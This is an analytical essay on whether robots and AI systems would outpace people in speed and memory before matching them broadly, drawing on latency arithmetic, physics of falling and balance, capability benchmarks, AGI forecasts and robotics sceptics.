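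A robot has further delays because it has to sense and move. For example, a robot might see a cup 30 centimetres from its hand and reach for it. If its cameras take 30 pictures per second, as in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the latest picture is on average 17 milliseconds old. Reading and preparing the picture might take another 10 milliseconds, and sending the command to the motors might take 1 millisecond.

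The model's own delay depends on the computer. If the model has 3 billion 16-bit parameters, they take up 6 GB. Four of the low-power memory modules that Ma and Patterson list deliver 204 GB per second, so reading the parameters once takes at least 29 milliseconds. If the model produces a chunk of movements in parallel, it may need to read them only once before the arm starts to move. A model that wrote each movement as seven tokens, one per motor, would need to read its parameters seven times, which would take about 206 milliseconds.

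The arm then has to cover the distance. It moves fastest if it accelerates for the first half and brakes for the second. With an acceleration *a*, covering a distance *d* takes

*t* = 2√(*d*/*a*).

For 30 centimetres at 5 metres per second squared, this is 0.49 seconds. The table shows the total time for the stages with a computer in the robot and with one in a data centre 1,000 kilometres away.

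| Stage | Computer in the robot | Remote computer |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest picture | 17 ms | 17 ms |
| Preparing the picture | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Network, both ways | none | 18 ms |
| One pass through the model | 29 ms | 1 ms |
| Command to the motors | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Moving the arm | 490 ms | 490 ms |
| Total | 547 ms | 537 ms |

Moving the arm takes nearly 90% of the time. An infinitely fast computer in the robot would save 29 milliseconds, or about 5%. An arm with four times the acceleration would halve its movement time and save 245 milliseconds, but it would need stronger motors and could injure someone more easily. The figures are illustrative, and a real model would take longer than the minimum, but even if it took five times as long, the arm would still account for most of the delay.

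Computing speed matters more when something unexpected happens. With a faster computer, a robot that looks only every half second could analyse every new picture, which would cut the longest wait between looks to about 33 milliseconds. To gain much more, the robot would then need a faster camera.

### On-board and remote computers

The remote computer in the example has a chip that reads memory at 8 TB per second, about 40 times as fast as the computer in the robot. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, and sending a 100-kilobyte picture over a connection of 100 million bits per second takes another 8 milliseconds. For a small model, these network delays cancel out most of the time the faster chip saves.

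A large model that reasons in words runs far faster on the remote computer than in the robot. At the speeds worked out in the previous section, the 50 GB model would take 49 seconds to produce a 200-token task plan in the robot and 1.25 seconds on the remote chip, and the network adds less than 2%. A model twice as large wouldn't fit in the robot's memory.

Remote computing also saves energy. By Ma and Patterson's figures, reading the parameters for all 200 tokens would take about 590 joules with the robot's low-power modules and 240 with the newest data-centre memory. The remote chip doesn't drain the robot's battery, and it can serve many robots each time it reads the parameters.

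A robot that relies on a remote computer can be delayed by its connection. A one-second delay is harmless while the robot plans a meal but dangerous while it carries a pan of hot oil. The robot therefore needs enough computing on board to stop safely or keep its balance by itself. A robot with separate models for planning and movement, like Gemini Robotics 2, could leave the planning to a distant computer and run the movement model on board.

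### Falling and balancing

Falling objects set a strict time limit. Ignoring air resistance, an object falls from height *h* in

*t* = √(2*h*/*g*),

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. A cup that slips off a counter 90 centimetres high lands after 0.43 seconds. A robot that looked only every half second could miss the fall completely.

The robot with the on-board computer needs 57 milliseconds to react, which leaves about 371 milliseconds for moving. If its hand doesn't have to stop at the end, it can travel ½*at*², or about 34 centimetres. If the model took no time to run, the hand could travel 40 centimetres. Doubling the arm's acceleration instead would let it travel 69 centimetres. People take about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so the robot has an advantage, but only if its arm is about as quick as theirs.

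Walking robots have to deal with their own fall. A robot that balances on its feet behaves roughly like a pendulum standing on its end. If its weight is at height *l* and it leans slightly, the lean eventually grows in proportion to

*e*^(*t*/*τ*), where *τ* = √(*l*/*g*).

For a robot with its weight one metre up, *τ* is 0.32 seconds. A small lean becomes nearly five times as large during a delay of half a second, which could be too much to correct. It grows by 20% during 57 milliseconds and by 9% during 28 milliseconds. Cutting the delay from half a second to a twentieth of a second could keep the robot upright, but cutting it further would help little.

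A fast mind could only partly escape these constraints by using a small body. Because *τ* depends on the square root of height, a robot would have to be 100 times shorter to fall in a tenth of the time. To a robot that thought 10,000 times faster than a person, objects would still seem to fall extremely slowly.

### Robots and people against the clock

A fair speed test would compare an unaided robot with a person using their own hands, on the same objects and to the same standard. Many published tests differ from this in important ways. Developers usually test their own robots and choose the objects and surroundings, as Yu and colleagues and Physical Intelligence did in the learning experiments described earlier. Independent testers could choose objects that the developers hadn't prepared for. Aggarwal and colleagues did something similar for software by testing many companies' models under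 the same conditions.

When a person steers a robot by remote control, its speed depends on that person's reactions and on the connection, so the run gives evidence about the arms and motors but almost none about the robot's own processing.

In the 96-robot trial by Yu and colleagues, each robot made about one attempt every four minutes, although packing the phone took only two to three. Much of the remaining time presumably went on judging each attempt and putting the objects back. If packing took two and a half of the four minutes, even a robot that packed instantly would make only 2.7 times as many attempts.

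A robot can be slower than a person at each job and still finish a large order sooner. Suppose a warehouse robot packs boxes at half a person's speed but works 20 hours a day. It would pack 25% more boxes a day than a person working an eight-hour shift, though a customer who needs one box immediately would still get it sooner from the person. A robot's top speed when moving between shelves depends mainly on its motors, wheels or legs, since even a car with no computer can outrun a person. Better computing helps more when the robot has to cross uneven ground or avoid people without slowing down.

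### Processes that keep their own pace

Many tasks include a process that nobody can speed up much, such as glue setting or bread rising. Heating often helps, since a rise of 10°C roughly doubles the speed of many chemical reactions, but too much heat ruins the product. Living things are even harder to speed up. Under good conditions, the bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes, so growing a billion cells from one takes 30 divisions, or about 10 hours. A laboratory robot would have to wait that long however fast it could analyse the result.

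Some tasks also have to go at a person's pace. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to move at a speed that person can bear, and a software agent that needs a person's decision has to wait for it. In some *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it has to do, so an agent that finishes before they arrive may get the task wrong. In some tasks, the agent can get certain information only by asking a simulated user.

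Connecting people's brains directly to computers might not remove the delay. Jiang notes that mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold during evolution, while the timing of their brain rhythms has hardly changed. One proposed reason is that muscles work in much the same way in all mammals, so a brain of any size has to send its commands at a pace the body can follow. People also learn physical skills by making errors, feeling them and correcting them, which takes repeated practice with a real body.

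While one experiment runs, a robot that thinks fast could plan the next or work on something else, and with enough equipment it could run many experiments at once. It could also choose its experiments more carefully, so that it needs fewer of them. Suppose experiments run one after another, each takes a day, and each has an independent one in ten chance of success. The first success would then take ten days on average. If more thought raised the chance to one in two, it would take two days. This works only if the robot already knows enough for the extra thought to improve its guesses.

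## Would speed and storage advantages come before broad parity?

Even if its arm moved too slowly to keep up with its processing, a robot could think faster than a person long before it matched people at everything else. The stronger version of the claim is that advantages in speed and storage would come first and broad parity later.

Part of it is true by definition. If ability *i* reaches the human level at time *Tᵢ*, broad parity arrives at

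*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*),

so no ability can arrive later than broad parity does. Some ability has to come first, whatever machines are like.

Predicting that speed and storage will reach the human level before broad parity is safer than predicting that they will be among the first abilities to do so. Suppose ten abilities, including these two, reach the human level in a random order. The chance that neither speed nor storage comes last is 80%, while the chance that they are the first two is 1 in 45, or about 2%. Someone who knew nothing about computers could therefore predict that both would come before broad parity and probably be right. Evidence about machines is needed mainly for the bolder prediction that they will come early and by a wide margin.

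### Reasons to expect this order

Speed and storage advantages would come before broad parity mainly because they depend largely on hardware. A company can buy a faster chip or a bigger disk, and most of the programs it runs will benefit. Common sense and dexterity require research, and robots won't reach broad parity until they match humans at whichever ability proves hardest.

Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are already superhuman at many tasks and lack only generality. This expectation follows partly from their definition of AGI, which sets a minimum level of performance for most tasks but no maximum. They also note that today's language models can take in several books in seconds.

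However, a program doesn't automatically have the strengths of its hardware. A processor can add billions of numbers per second without a mistake, but language models running on such processors used to get sums of large numbers wrong. A model does arithmetic with patterns it has learned, so it doesn't benefit directly from the processor's accuracy unless it can call a calculator program. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models improved suddenly at these sums once people prompted them to work step by step. Such sudden jumps make it hard to predict which ability will come next.

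Researchers call a profile of very strong and very weak abilities "jagged". *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers a mathematical theory of why such profiles arise. It treats training as a limited amount of change to a network's parameters. If most of that change keeps going to a few abilities, the gains must be uneven, unless progress in one ability carries over to others.

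The theory implies that the order in which abilities emerge depends partly on what companies choose to work on. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) suggests that leading models were weak at audio because large companies gave it low priority, and notes that voice models from a small company, Sesame AI, were far better. Robots might likewise have become dexterous sooner if companies had invested as much in hands as in chatbots.

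*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a date for AGI makes sense even if abilities stay uneven, as long as AGI means performing every task at the level of a human expert. Some researchers object that such a date means little because there is no single quantity to track. The paper's argument also applies to broad parity, which requires every ability to reach a set level.

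### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but had great difficulty matching a one-year-old at perception and movement. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. It seems paradoxical because people find seeing much easier than long division and expect the same to be true for machines.

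The paradox supports the forecast that speed and storage advantages would come before broad parity. Korteling and colleagues' point about evolution helps explain why. The brain didn't evolve to multiply long numbers or memorize tables, so people do these tasks poorly enough that a simple machine can outperform them.

A newer explanation is that robots lack training data. The internet supplied language models with trillions of words, but nobody had recorded comparable amounts of touch and force. Both explanations predict the same order but differ on how long the gap will last. If the problem is mainly data, fleets of robots that record their own experience could close the gap fairly quickly. If dexterity also takes an enormous amount of computation, more data won't be enough. The fleet that learned to pack phones in a day is evidence for the data explanation, at least for single skills.

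The paradox is only a rough rule. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, and others, such as predicting earthquakes, are hard for both. Computers also matched people on one test of perception, a standard image recognition test, in about 2015, years before they could write a good essay.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists graduate-level science among the areas where AI has passed experts, and household tasks among those where people are still ahead of robots. It gives a score of 87.7% for OpenAI's o3 on the science questions in December 2024.

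### From matching people to beating them

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that once AI systems reach the human level at a task, they often become much better than any person almost immediately. He says this is because computers already have speed, memory and focus that brains can't match, and lack only the software. His example is Go, where programs struggled against people for years and then quickly surpassed them.

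The history of Go fits this well. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. By October 2017, its successor AlphaGo Zero had beaten the version that played Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's AI chips instead of 48.

Chess took much longer. A program first beat a person in a tournament in 1967, but the opponent was a weak player, and no program beat the world champion in a match until 1997. How soon machines pass people therefore depends on which people they are compared with. Games also suit machines unusually well, because a program can practise them without waiting for physical events.

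If Hendrycks is right, robots will have the speed and memory before the software is ready, and these advantages will become useful as soon as it is. A robot that lacked only the ability to learn from experience might surpass people at many tasks at once when it gained that ability, because it would already read faster and know more. Broad parity might then last only briefly before the robot was far ahead. Hendrycks also suggests that AI systems could think a million times faster than people, but this figure comes from comparing processors with neurons, which is a poor guide to the speed of thought.

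### What measured profiles show

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al.) gives the most direct evidence because it scores speed, long-term storage and long-term retrieval separately, as three of ten abilities worth ten points each.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
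| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in two years, but none of the increase came from speed, storage or retrieval. On a simple reading, the abilities expected to improve first did not improve.

The speed score covers ten kinds of simple task, worth one point each. Both models earned full points for reading, writing and arithmetic and none for the other seven, which include finding a target in a picture, reacting to a signal and moving a pointer. Scoring is capped at the human level, so a model that reads a hundred times faster than a person earns the same point as one that is barely faster. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the models worked at 30% of human speed.

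Khoja and Hiscott explain the pattern similarly. GPT-5 was much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but slower at some tasks that involved sound, images or operating a computer. It also sometimes reasoned at length about questions that needed little thought. Robots depend heavily on the tasks where GPT-5 was slow, so their speed advantage in 2025 was largely confined to text and numbers.

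A model can earn up to four storage points for linking pieces of information, such as a face and the name of someone it met yesterday. It can earn up to three more for remembering the gist of a story or film, and three for exact recall, such as an address a user mentioned earlier in the day. For retrieval, it can earn up to six points for producing ideas and words fluently and four for not making things up. Both models' retrieval points came entirely from fluency.

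GPT-5 therefore had an enormous store of old facts but no lasting memory of new events. *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that might not remember which plants it watered last week. The claim that robots could store more than people is well supported if storage means capacity, but these scores are evidence against it if storage includes forming new memories.

*From Checklists to Clusters* objects to giving every ability the same weight. A system scoring 90% for speed and zero for storage would earn nine points from the two, although a system that retains nothing hardly seems generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a high total can hide a serious weakness, and recommend reporting the whole profile. Broad parity depends only on the lowest score, which was zero for both models.

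By August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports an earlier, slightly different total of 58% for GPT-5.

Evidence about later models is more scattered. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, reported in April that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on its test of factual knowledge but made up answers more often than the best models did. Higher accuracy on such a test doesn't necessarily make a model more reliable. On the same kind of test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of questions correctly and made up answers to 88% of the rest, or about 40% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43% correctly but made up answers to only 58% of the rest, or about 33% of all questions.

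*Cognitive Dark Matter* (March 2026) still lists updating knowledge among the things that are difficult for AI models. Models have since become much better at learning within a session. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests this with unfamiliar games whose rules they must work out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on another that improved its memory. The gap between these two scores suggests that memory was a major reason for the remaining failures. But Forrester credits Astra with learning by itself for only one session, so the result is little evidence that it can keep new memories for weeks.

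A framework from Google DeepMind could test more cleanly whether speed and storage advantages come before broad parity. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would report how many people a system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties. They leave out processing speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but recommend measuring it alongside the ten. A system that beat the median person in all ten would be close to broad parity for mental work, and testers could then check whether it had passed people in speed earlier. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method only with imaginary systems, and they consider existing benchmarks inadequate for applying it.

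### Could the first general system be slow?

The first system to match people at everything might need so much test-time compute that it would be slower or more expensive than they are. Developers often achieve a new ability by using a lot of computation, then make it more efficient. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced AI systems might need much more computing power, which could offset falling costs.

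This happened with ARC-AGI-1, an older test in which a system must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88%, taking about 14 minutes per puzzle. The test's organizers later estimated that the model cost $4,500 per puzzle, about 900 times the roughly $5 they had paid people.

A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. The cost had fallen nearly 400-fold but was still more than twice what the people were paid. Costs may fall unusually fast on a famous benchmark because many developers try to improve their scores on it.

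If a system starts out *R* times more expensive than a person and its cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, it catches up after

*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

years. At the factor of 4 a year that Genewein and colleagues use for better hardware and algorithms, a system that was 900 times too expensive would need 4.9 years.

The same formula applies to speed, but progress may be slower. More chips can't speed up one copy by much, and memory has become only about 33% faster each year. At that rate, a system that took ten times as long as a person would need about eight years to catch up through faster memory alone.

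Shorter reasoning can make models faster much sooner. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens than its predecessor on the same set of tests, so it would finish in about 60% of the time if both models wrote at the same speed. But running the tests cost about 20% more with GPT-5.5.

A slow first AGI is therefore possible, but it probably wouldn't stay slow for long. It would refute a strict version of the claim about speed, that a robot must think faster than people before it matches them in other ways. It would not affect the claim about storage, since a slow system could still store more facts than people do. Some definitions rule out a slow AGI. Burnell and colleagues trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who required AI systems to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed".

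### Knowledge without discovery

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models had memorized so much human knowledge without using it to make discoveries. He suggested that a person who knew that much medicine would surely notice that a treatment for one disease might work for another.

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson made a famous discovery of this kind using facts already in print. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a later clinical trial supported the idea.

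A large store of facts makes such connections possible but hard to find. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters stores 2 trillion bits, and each fact takes 100 bits. It then holds 20 billion facts, which form about 2 × 10²⁰ pairs. A million copies of the model, each checking one pair per second, would take more than six million years to check them all. The model therefore needs a good way to choose which facts to compare, much as a chess program needs a good way to choose which moves to consider.

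There are other likely reasons. For years, most language models only answered questions, and nobody asked them to spend days on an open problem. Their parameters were frozen, so they couldn't build up expertise from failed attempts. In March 2026, *Cognitive Dark Matter* still listed genuinely new explanations among the things models struggled to produce.

AI has since produced new results in mathematics. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, which anyone can check with algebra. Genewein and colleagues list several larger results from 2026, some verified much more thoroughly than others.

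| Result | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers | Proposed proof, formalized in Lean |
| Hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI | Many formalized in Lean |
| A proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid | Announced by OpenAI |
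| Refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve | Candidates only |

Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This makes reasoning errors very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 and warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

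Even if only the formally checked results hold up, these systems now make discoveries as well as store knowledge. But mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a proof without doing an experiment, while a robot chemist would have to wait for its reactions. Genewein and colleagues also describe such work as possible only with a very large amount of computing.

The timing supports the forecast about storage. Language models could recall more facts than any person by about 2023, but they didn't produce notable mathematics until two or three years later. A machine can evidently have a very large memory for some time before it can use that memory well.

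### Forecasts of speed and general AI

In June 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt published *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, a forecast of the language models of 2030. He expected them to process words about five times as fast as people think, with a range from half as fast to 20 times as fast. He took the speed of human thought to be 380 words per minute. At 1.3 tokens to a word, his central forecast is

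5 × 380 × 1.3 / 60 ≈ 41 tokens per second.

Many commercial models were already faster than this in 2025. At 100 tokens per second, a model writes about 12 times as fast as Steinhardt estimates a person thinks, which is already within the range he forecast for 2030. He also expected that developers could reach 125 times human speed by paying more for each operation.

The comparison assumes that a word of machine reasoning contributes as much to solving a problem as a word of human thought. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning produces nearly 7,700 words, which would take the person about 20 minutes to think. At 100 tokens per second, the model finishes in 100 seconds. But if the person could solve the problem with 500 words of thought, they would need only about 80 seconds and finish first.

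Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary much more, partly because people define it differently. Khoja and Hiscott report that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. A month earlier, Jack Clark of Anthropic had predicted that AI would outdo Nobel laureates in many fields by the end of 2027 at the latest. Clark's forecast could come true without broad parity, since an AI could do chemistry at a Nobel laureate's level and still be unable to remember what happened the day before.

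Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. The other nine abilities can contribute at most 90 points, so such a model would need more than 5 out of 10 for storage, however many facts it knew.

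Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to solve the remaining problems with speed, but think long-term storage needs a breakthrough about as important as the first reasoning models. Their view supports the claim that advantages in speed and stored facts would come before broad parity, but it implies that the ability to keep learning and form new memories could be one of the last to arrive.

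Forecasts of broad parity depend heavily on how it is defined. In a late 2023 survey, more than 2,700 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation instead, they gave the same chance by 2116. Because AI has progressed rapidly since then, both dates now look late to many researchers, but the 69-year gap between answers to two similar questions is a good reason to distrust any single date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that experts still disagreed about how far AI would advance in specialized fields by 2028 to 2030.

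### Sceptics about robots

Khoja's forecast covers only mental abilities, and several sceptics think physical ones will take much longer. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, predicted in 2018 that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. In a 2017 essay, he warned that people see a machine perform one task well and assume it has the general competence a person would need for that task. For example, a program that correctly labels a photograph of people playing frisbee may contain no information about whether a frisbee can fly.

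In a 2025 essay, Brooks argued that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by watching videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, and videos record none of what they detect. Nobody has collected touch data comparable to the text and images that other kinds of AI learned from.

In the charger and phone experiments by Yu and colleagues, robots became reliable at delicate work, which counts against the strongest version of this argument. But each model learned only one task, with objects the researchers had chosen. Broad parity would require a robot that can handle whatever it finds in a stranger's kitchen, and Brooks's doubts about such a robot remain reasonable.

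Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, wrote in 2014 that the gap between current computing and human-level AI was as wide as the gap between current space flight and faster-than-light travel. This now looks too pessimistic about language and mathematics, though no robot has closed the gap in practical skills. In a 2017 paper, he argued that there are several kinds of intelligence rather than a single quantity, and distinguished those that come from the shape of the body, from acting as a swarm, from individual learning and from social life. A faster processor mainly helps with individual learning, so a robot could improve greatly at that and still be poor at the others.

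The astronomer Martin Rees has described machines that calculate far better than people but lack their general intelligence. He noted that a computer could beat the world chess champion while robots were still clumsier than a child at moving the pieces on a real board. AI systems in the early 2020s were similar, with a large lead in calculation and recall but serious weaknesses elsewhere. His description also allows for an outcome that most forecasts leave out, in which robots keep their lead in speed and storage indefinitely but never reach broad parity because at least one human ability stays permanently out of reach.
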